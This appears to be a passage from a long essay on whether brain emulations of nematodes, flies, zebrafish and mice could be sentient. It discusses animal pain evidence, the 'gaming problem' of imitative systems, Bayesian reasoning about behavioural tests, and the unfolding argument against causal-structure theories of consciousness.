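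If Barron and Klein are right, flies have some kind of experience, but a fly might experience which way it is facing without ever feeling good or bad. The pain criteria are more useful for judging whether flies can feel bad, because if flies are conscious at all, their flexible responses to harm suggest that some of their experiences are unpleasant.

### Zebrafish and mice

Zebrafish are vertebrates, so their brains share a basic plan with those of mice and humans. Key and the biologist Lynne Sneddon disagree about whether fish feel pain. Adult zebrafish normally prefer a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one. When Sneddon injected some of them with acid and dissolved a painkiller in the bare tank's water, the injected fish spent more time there. This result comes close to meeting the criterion that Birch and colleagues find most persuasive. Goldfish and trout also make trade-offs, according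 to Brown and Birch.

The evidence for zebrafish larvae is weaker, although they are the fish that modellers are most likely to simulate. In another study, Sneddon's group put five-day-old larvae in dilute acid. The larvae swam less, and painkillers in the water prevented this. That might mean the acid hurt them, but a drug that blocked nociception would have the same effect in an animal that felt nothing.

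There is much less doubt about mice. They have a neocortex, and their close relatives, laboratory rats, would meet all eight criteria. In one study, thirsty rats that had to go through a tunnel to reach a drink drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the liquid was sweeter. From these two effects, researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Scientists have done far more of this research on rats than on most other mammals, but Birch and colleagues think it is reasonable to generalise to related species.

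A few scientists doubt that mice are sentient. Weir reports that the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls attributes sentience only to animals with certain brain mechanisms found in primates. On that view, even a perfect emulation of a mouse would feel nothing. But almost everyone who doubts that a simulated mouse could feel has reasons other than doubt about real mice.

### The New York Declaration

In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Silene's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) reproduces the text. The group wrote that the scientific case for consciousness in birds and in mammals other than humans is strong. For the remaining vertebrates, and for many invertebrates such as insects, they claimed only "at least a realistic possibility" that the animals are conscious. They added that when such a possibility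 exists, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

The signatories therefore put mice in the first group and both zebrafish and flies in the second. They don't claim that flies are conscious or feel pain, and they don't mention nematodes. They also don't say how likely a "realistic possibility" is or how much an insect's experience would matter. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Insects and other animals have consciousness, experts declare* (2024) is stronger than the Declaration.

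Some scientists object even to this cautious wording. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that people at the launch argued about whether to issue a declaration at all. A critic in The Transmitter calls the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research, and notes that the number of signatories had grown from over 280 to 480. The signatures show that many researchers take insect consciousness seriously, but they add no evidence beyond the experiments.

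### Whether neuron number affects moral weight

If flies and mice both feel pain, people still have to decide how much a fly's pain counts. One suggestion is to use the number of neurons, because more neurons might allow an animal to have more experience at once or to feel pain more intensely. If moral weight were proportional to neuron number, a mouse's pain would count about 500 times as much as a fly's. A thousand simulated flies on one chip would then count as much as two mice, since both groups have about 140 million neurons.

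The main argument against using neuron counts to judge how much an animal's pain matters is that most neurons may have little to do with how bad a pain feels. The human cerebellum, for example, has a huge share of the brain's neurons but no apparent role in experience. A programmer could also replace each neuron in a simulated mouse with two that always fire together and each have half the original's effect on its targets. The model would have twice as many neurons and behave exactly as before, but it is hard to believe that its pain would matter twice as much.

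Neuron count may be more useful for judging whether an animal feels anything than for judging its moral weight, because a tiny nervous system has less room for the complex processing that many scientists associate with sentience. Brown and Birch say the count is still not decisive, since a single neuron can contain complex mechanisms. For moral weight, the relevant number might be how many neurons take part in feeling, which nobody knows for any animal.

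### The best-simulated animals are the least likely to be sentient

The animals with the best simulations are also the ones whose sentience is most doubtful:

| Animal | Progress towards an emulation | Evidence that the living animal is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | Wiring available since 1986; a simulated worm with a body approaches food | Learning and trade-offs, some of which a few neurons can explain |
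| Fruit fly | Full wiring of brain and nerve cord; 91% of testable predictions correct in one brain model | Six of the eight criteria, but experts disagree |
| Zebrafish larva | Recordings of up to 80% of neurons, too slow to show spikes | A vertebrate brain and responses to painkillers; better evidence in adults |
| Mouse | A model of the cortex with statistical wiring and no body | A brain much like a human's; rats would meet all eight criteria |

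The features that make an animal's brain easy to simulate also make the animal less likely to be sentient. A nematode has so few neurons that researchers can map them all and trace some of its choices from start to finish. The explanations they find are short, which is a reason to doubt that the worm feels anything. The mouse is a strong candidate for sentience because its brain is so much like a human's, but such a brain is large and expensive to map.

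Suppose, for illustration, that flies have a 30% chance of being sentient and mice a 95% chance. A perfect fly emulation would then have about the same chance of being sentient as a mouse model with a 32% chance of capturing what makes mice sentient, assuming that computers are equally capable of realising either kind of sentience. A modest improvement to a mouse model could therefore matter more than perfecting a fly emulation, although today's mouse models probably have far less than a 32% chance of capturing what makes mice sentient.

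The zebrafish larva might be the first animal that could be simulated faithfully and is reasonably likely to be sentient. At current prices, mapping its brain would cost around $10 million, about a third as much as mapping a fly's. Key would say that an emulation of the larva would feel nothing because fish feel nothing. Anyone who finds Sneddon's experiments convincing would have more reason to worry about this emulation than about a fly's, but would still need better evidence about the larva.

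## What it would show if a simulated animal behaved like the real one

People believe that mice feel pain largely because of how mice act. A mouse with a burnt paw licks the paw and keeps weight off it, and an injured rodent may make an effort to get a painkiller. If a simulated mouse did the same, it would seem arbitrary to say that only the real one is in pain. This argument from consistency has some force, but how much depends on why the simulated mouse behaves as it does.

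### The argument from consistency

In *To know if we've created sentient AI* (York University's YFile, 2023), Andrews and Birch imagine a robot rat that passes every test a real rat passes. They don't think this would be enough to show that the robot is sentient, but they make an exception for a robot that runs a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain. If the emulation showed the same signs that convinced scientists the animal feels pain, Andrews and Birch would take the possibility of pain seriously, and they don't think the change from carbon to silicon would be a good reason to dismiss it.

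In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) would count an emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it moved around a real or virtual environment and showed the behaviour that made the real animal a candidate. He admits that sentience might depend on a feature so small that a modeller could reproduce all of the animal's behaviour without copying that feature, but he thinks people should not risk treating the emulation as non-sentient on that basis.

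The exception exists because behaviour is evidence of pain only if pain is a good explanation of it. When a living mouse guards its paw, the main alternative to pain is that some unconscious mechanism makes it do so. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch points out that nobody has to worry that the mouse has learned what humans find persuasive and is acting on it. With a simulated mouse, it is always also possible that someone built it to act like an injured mouse.

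People have evidence about living mice from their brains, which are much like human brains, as well as from their behaviour. The evidence from brains applies to a simulated mouse only to the extent that the model reproduces the brain. Consistency requires people to treat similar evidence similarly, but the evidence about two animals may be very different even when they behave the same way.

### Four flies that walk and groom

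Suppose four simulated flies look the same but work differently. Each walks across a screen, stops to clean itself when dust lands on its antennae, and walks on.

One fly is an animation. An artist drew its leg movements, and a short script plays the grooming clip whenever there is dust. Its behaviour shows that the artist watched flies carefully, but it is not evidence that anything in the computer resembles a fly's brain.

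Another simulated fly runs on a controller that learned to imitate recordings of real flies. Its training rewarded it only for moving like a fly, so any internal mechanism that produced the right movements would have been good enough. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that such mechanisms can vary even when the task is simple. They examined 30 small networks that had learned to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were right every time, but ten needed only two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. If networks with the same training on such a simple task differ inside, a controller that imitates a fly is unlikely to have learned the mechanism a real fly uses to walk.

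The next fly, like the one Eon Systems built, has a real connectome between inputs and outputs that programmers designed or trained. Its wiring may determine when it grooms, while the trained controller determines how its legs move. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about one part of the system, the connectome. Shuffling the connections would help to show how much that part contributes.

The last fly is an emulation. Its makers measured the properties of its cells and synapses, connected them to a simulated body, and never adjusted anything to make it walk or groom. If it does both anyway, the best explanation is probably that the model contains much of what makes real flies walk and groom. Nobody has built such a fly, but a robot worm from 2014 gives a rough idea of one. Birch describes how the OpenWorm project connected an early model of the worm's nervous system to a Lego robot, with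 a sonar sensor in place of touch and motors in place of muscles. Nobody programmed particular behaviours, yet stimulating the robot's "nose" made it stop, and stimulating its food sensor made it move forward. These are very simple reactions, and the builders had chosen which neurons to connect to the sensor and the motors, so the robot is only slight evidence that the model worked like a worm.

A simulation can reproduce behaviour that nobody fitted it to and still use the wrong mechanism. A single neuron helps a living worm steer towards an attractive smell. One part of the neuron's axon tracks the position of the head as it sweeps from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A point neuron has no separate parts, so a network of point neurons would have to steer towards the smell in some other way. An observer who watched only the simulated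 worm's path might never notice the difference.

### The gaming problem

Andrews and Birch call the difficulty with imitators the gaming problem. A system games a test of sentience when it uses data about human behaviour to reproduce the signs that people find convincing, without having the capacity those signs normally indicate. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Their main example is a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people describe their feelings, so a moving description of fear is no longer good evidence that it is afraid.

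The problem also affects behaviour without words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when pressed, so that medical students can learn how hard to press. The robot only registers pressure and displays the matching expression, which isn't enough for pain under any credible theory, but a visitor who didn't know it was a training robot might be horrified.

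Birch compares such cases to oil companies that learn which criteria a "green" investment fund uses and then meet them without becoming greener. He adds that a company with a perfect score may even be less likely to be green than one that fails a few criteria, because a company that wasn't trying to satisfy an imperfect list probably wouldn't match it exactly.

According to Birch, the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals, and may affect other systems "to intermediate degrees". This seems right for an ideal emulation, which contains no information about what people find persuasive. It is less clear for the models people are likely to build. Birch warns that a system's designer may learn the criteria and build the system to satisfy them, and modellers know how a fly or a mouse is supposed to behave.

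The imitating fly controller doesn't quite fit Andrews and Birch's description of gaming, because it learned from recordings of flies, not from human data. But it has the same effect on the evidence, because its training rewarded it for producing the movements that observers later take as a sign of a fly-like mechanism. A connectome model can have the same problem if its makers adjust thousands of unknown synapse strengths until the simulated animal guards a wound. Even with wiring copied from a real animal, the guarding would mostly show that the adjustment had worked.

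This kind of adjustment is a matter of degree. Shiu and colleagues adjusted one number, using one response to sugar, which could hardly have made their model imitate the fly's grooming circuit. Similarly, fitting a simulated mouse's synapses to recordings of walking does not train the model to respond to burns. The important question is whether the behaviour being tested, or something very close to it, influenced how the model was built.

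Researchers who reviewed five strategies for assessing artificial sentience write on The Ethics Blog (2025) that functional and behavioural markers can't count as evidence of experience, because artificial systems learn human traits from human data. This warning is reasonable for chatbots but too broad for simulated animals. A model of a fly's wiring built without data on wound-tending would have no obvious way to copy that behaviour.

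Birch gives another example that avoids the problem. Suppose a population of virtual creatures, about as complex as fruit flies, evolves for thousands of generations in a realistic simulated world. Nobody shows them an insect, yet they begin to tend their injuries, avoid places where they were hurt and weigh harm against reward. Birch says that this would not be mimicry and that we should treat the creatures as sentience candidates. They might still have evolved unconscious ways of protecting their bodies, since natural selection can favor these too. But the same doubt applies to living insects, whereas the robotic patient raises an additional one.

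### How much a wound-tending test can show

It matters whether anyone fitted the models to the behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers have 1,000 models of a mouse, and 100 of them reproduce whatever makes mice sentient. A model picked at random then has a 10% chance of satisfying premise 2. The researchers simulate a burn on one paw in each model and see whether the simulated mouse licks and guards the paw.

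Suppose 100 of 1,000 models reproduce what makes mice sentient. If the makers of all 1,000 trained them on recordings of injured mice, nearly all will pass the behavioral test. Say that 95% pass, whether or not they reproduce what makes mice sentient. Then 95 of the 100 models that reproduce it pass, and so do 855 of the other 900. Of the 950 models that pass, 95 reproduce it, which is 10%, the same share as among all 1,000, so passing is no evidence that a model reproduces what makes mice sentient.

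Now suppose that none of the makers used any data about injuries. Guarding a paw is hard to do by luck, so perhaps 60% of the good models pass but only 10% of the others. That gives 60 good models and 90 others. A model that passes now has a 60 in 150, or 40%, chance of being good. The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem, is:

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / P(pass)

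P(good | pass) is the chance that a model is good given that it passed, and P(pass) is the share of all models that pass. In the example, P(good | pass) is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.4.

A test that can raise the probability must also be able to lower it. In the second case, 40 good models and 810 bad ones fail, so a model that fails has just under a 5% chance of being good. In the first case, the chance stays at 10% whether the model passes or fails. The key number is the ratio of the good models' pass rate to the bad models' pass rate, which is 1 for the trained models and 6 for the others. Birch makes the same assumption without the numbers when he says that a list of markers is useful only if the markers are much more likely to occur together with sentience than without it.

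Several different tests would be more persuasive than one. If a model with a 40% chance of being good passed a second, unrelated test with the same ratio of 6, that chance would rise to 80%. But licking a burnt paw and keeping weight off it may depend on the same small circuit, in which case seeing both behaviours would be little more persuasive than seeing one.

Choosing which results to publish can also weaken the evidence. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 versions of a model, none of them good, and each has an independent 10% chance of guarding its paw by luck. There is about an 88% chance that at least one will do so. If the laboratory shows only its best video, a team with 20 bad models is almost as likely to have such a video as a team with 20 good ones. A viewer who initially saw a 10% chance that the models were good should raise that to only about 11%.

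A perfect performance can also be evidence that a model is only an imitator. Suppose half of the models are genuine attempts at emulation that pass 60% of the time, and half are imitators that pass 95% of the time. A viewer who can't tell which is which should raise their estimate of the chance that a model is an imitator from 50% to 61% after seeing it pass.

This test bears on premise 2, whether the model reproduces what makes mice sentient, but not on premise 3, whether a computer can realise it. Even if computers can't, a faithful simulation of a mouse should still guard its simulated paw, because the program calculates what the muscles do. People who disagree about premise 3 therefore expect the same behaviour. If there is a 95% chance that mice are sentient and a 50% chance that computers can realise sentience, a success the model wasn't fitted to produce raises the chance that the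 simulated mouse feels from about 5% to 19%. Even if behaviour proved premise 2, that chance would be only 47.5%.

### The unfolding argument

The models discussed so far may behave like the animal in some situations but not in others. Even two networks that behave identically in every situation can differ inside.

In a network with feedback, signals travel round loops, so a unit can affect its own later state. An engineer can remove the loops without changing the network's behaviour by giving it a new set of units for each step in time. Take the two-unit network used earlier to explain integrated information, in which X and Y swap values. The unfolded version has units X<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>1</sub> for the first step, X<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> for the second, and so on. X<sub>1</sub> sends its value to Y<sub>2</sub>, and Y<sub>1</sub> sends its value to X<sub>2</sub>. Any outside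 input goes to the units for the step at which it arrives. The values at each step are the same as in the original network, but signals only move forward.

This works for any number of steps that the engineer chooses in advance. For an animal, the unfolded network would be impractically large. Unfolding one hour of a fly model that runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would take 36 million copies of 140,000 neurons, or about 5 trillion units. But the argument only requires that such a network be possible.

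Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, use this against theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. Two examples are integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that consciousness depends on feedback in the brain. Both imply that a network without feedback is never conscious. Yet the unfolded version of a conscious person's brain would say and do exactly what the person does, including describing its experiences. If scientists trust such reports, the unfolded network's reports count against the theories. If they don't, they seem to have no way to test any theory of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues conclude that these theories are "either false or outside the realm of science."

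Tononi and Koch, who support integrated information theory, write in *Consciousness* (2014) that a feed-forward network can match the behaviour of one with feedback and have no consciousness. They say that behaviour offers "a good first guess" about whether people and other naturally evolved organisms are conscious, but that no behavioural test could settle whether a machine is.

Defenders of the theory reply to Doerig and colleagues that scientists don't have to rely on behaviour alone. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises them as saying that it is fair to use what is known about the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with a black box that behaves the same. On this view, scientists can develop a theory by studying people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports they have no reason to trust.

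He and colleagues quantified both sides of this dispute by comparing a network of four noisy units with feedback to a chain of units without it. Anyone who set the input and read the output two steps later would get the same results from both, however many trials they ran, although the first network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the second has none. But recording one unit inside the network would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four would take about four trials.

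The defenders are therefore right that scientists can tell the two networks apart by looking inside. But a recording can't show which network is conscious, or whether either is. For that, scientists have to trust a theory that they tested on people. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that integrated information theory undermines this trust because it separates consciousness from anything measurable. The theory starts from people's reports about their experience, but if it is true, those reports would have been the same without the experience.

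This is a serious drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one. A human brain may reliably connect experience to reports even if some strange machine could produce the same reports without it.

The unfolding argument is also awkward for some functionalists. An unfolded mouse has different components, connected differently, so Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that it feels what a mouse feels. Pelczar, who thinks only inputs and outputs matter, could say that it does. Anyone who thinks feeling requires more than the right inputs and outputs has to look inside the simulation, however closely its behavior matches the animal's.

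### Harder tests

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, discuss how to test an emulated human. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. They want to test both the activity in the network and what the person can do. The behavioural tests include mazes, remembering a shape after a delay, planning puzzles and recalling personal memories.

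In Linssen and Koene's tests, the goal is for the emulation to match the original, not to get a high score. An emulation of a person with dyslexia should also have dyslexia, and a simulated mouse that solves a maze faster than the mouse it copies is a worse emulation than one that matches its speed. Many of the tests need language, but mazes and delayed-choice tasks work for mice, and some simpler versions work for flies.

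Behaviour outside the range the modellers fitted is more informative than behaviour inside it. Zanichelli and colleagues include this in a scale for rating brain models. The lowest rating goes to models with no behaviour, the next ratings to those that behave correctly in some or all of the situations that resemble their data, and the highest to those that also behave correctly in new ones. The scale also rates learning by whether it lasts seconds, days or years. A modeller who had fitted a simulated fly to walking on flat ground could put it on a slope, remove a leg or reverse what it sees when it turns. Real flies respond to those changes in particular ways, and an imitator whose data didn't include them would probably fall over or do something a fly wouldn't.

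A drug would be an especially relevant test for pain. Suppose modellers gave a simulated mouse the right opioid receptors, using measurements from single cells and no data on behaviour. Suppose also that a virtual dose of morphine reduced the mouse's guarding of a burnt paw by about as much as a real dose does, and that a drug that blocked the receptors restored the guarding. Both results together would be hard to explain as simple imitation. The evidence would be stronger still if the injured mouse learned to go where it could get the drug, which would satisfy the criterion that Birch and colleagues find especially persuasive in living animals.

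Researchers can also silence neurons in the model and then in the animal, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding. The method is demanding because the right behaviour has to disappear for the right reason. The four flies would do very differently:

| Simulated fly | Behaviour in an unfamiliar situation | Silencing a particular neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | Does whatever the script says, or nothing | Impossible, because it has no neurons |
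| Trained controller | May cope if its training was varied | Impossible to compare, because none of its units corresponds to a fly's neuron |
| Connectome with trained inputs and outputs | Depends on both the wiring and the training | Comparable for neurons in the connectome, but not for the controller that moves the legs |
| Emulation | Should respond as a fly does | Should have the same effect as in a fly, for any neuron |

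A third method is to test whether the model predicts neural activity that researchers recorded but didn't use to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues report the first standard benchmarks for this, in which a model uses earlier recordings and the connectome to predict what the neurons will do next. These benchmarks test what happens inside the animal, which comparing behaviour doesn't do. But a purely statistical program may also predict activity well without copying its causes, especially when recordings are slow, because each measurement is then often close to the last one.

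Incomplete recordings can also fail to distinguish between different networks. In one type of network that He and colleagues studied, two of the five units were hidden, and recordings of the other three depended only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Hidden units with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore produce the same recordings as units with 0.64 and 0.5, however long anyone recorded. Setting the state of one hidden unit once was enough to tell such networks apart. Real brains are far more complicated, but the example shows why prediction and silencing work best together, since some of what recordings miss may show up only when researchers interfere.

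The tests also have to rule out effects of the software. Linssen and Koene warn that time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in unison. Someone who thinks, like Godfrey-Smith, that brain rhythms matter for consciousness could mistake this synchrony for a real feature of the animal. Rerunning the model with shorter steps would reveal the mistake, because the false rhythm would fade.

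Linssen and Koene conclude that a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation's fidelity. Some processes, such as the regulation of blood flow, may have effects on behaviour that nobody would notice without a test designed to find them. They also point out that people disagree about which capacities give an emulation moral status. A simulated mouse could therefore pass every available test and still lack something that matters, either because no one had tested for it or because no test of that kind could detect it.

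### How far behaviour should move each view

A functionalist has the most reason to change their mind. For someone who is certain that computers can realise sentience and 95% confident that mice are sentient, the wound-tending in the example, which the simulation was not fitted to produce, raises the chance that the simulated mouse is sentient from 9.5% to 38%. If the mouse also responded to painkillers, learned from injury and changed its behaviour in the expected ways when researchers silenced its neurons, a functionalist could reasonably think that it probably feels pain. The trained imitator's behaviour should barely change their view.

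Behaviour is less persuasive for a simulated fly, even to a functionalist. A simulation that behaved exactly like a real fly would be no more likely to have feelings than the fly is. Studying it might even make feelings seem less likely in both, because researchers could trace a fly's apparently flexible choices through every neuron and might find that some have explanations as short as the worm's. Functionalists who had attributed feelings to flies because of those choices would then have less reason to do so.

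Someone who accepts integrated information theory, or who is persuaded by Searle's comparison with a storm, should not treat a simulated animal's behaviour as evidence that it is conscious, at least if the simulation runs on an ordinary computer.

Seth's version of biological naturalism is a little easier to challenge with behavioural evidence, because it draws on Godfrey-Smith and Cao's argument that non-living replacement parts would change an animal's behaviour. That argument would look much weaker if a simulation with no real metabolism matched mice in a wide range of hard tests. Seth could still say that feeling requires real self-maintenance, since that claim doesn't depend on how the simulation behaves. If detailed simulations kept failing even after modellers had good data, this would be some evidence for his view. Missing data are enough to explain today's failures, so those failures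 don't support it.

Those who favour precaution can respond to behaviour without settling any of this. On Birch's view, an emulated mouse that showed a real mouse's signs of pain would be a sentience candidate, even for someone who thought it probably felt nothing. Its behaviour would also help researchers work out what might harm it. If it learned to avoid a place where certain of its cells had been active, they would have a reason to limit activity in those cells.

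But precaution based on appearances could protect the wrong systems. The robotic patient's grimace is no reason to spare it, while an emulated insect might do little to move a casual observer. Birch expects people to dismiss such emulations easily, as they have long dismissed living insects. A model without a body is even easier to overlook, but its lack of behaviour would be no better evidence that it felt nothing than the silence of the patients whose doctors made that mistake.
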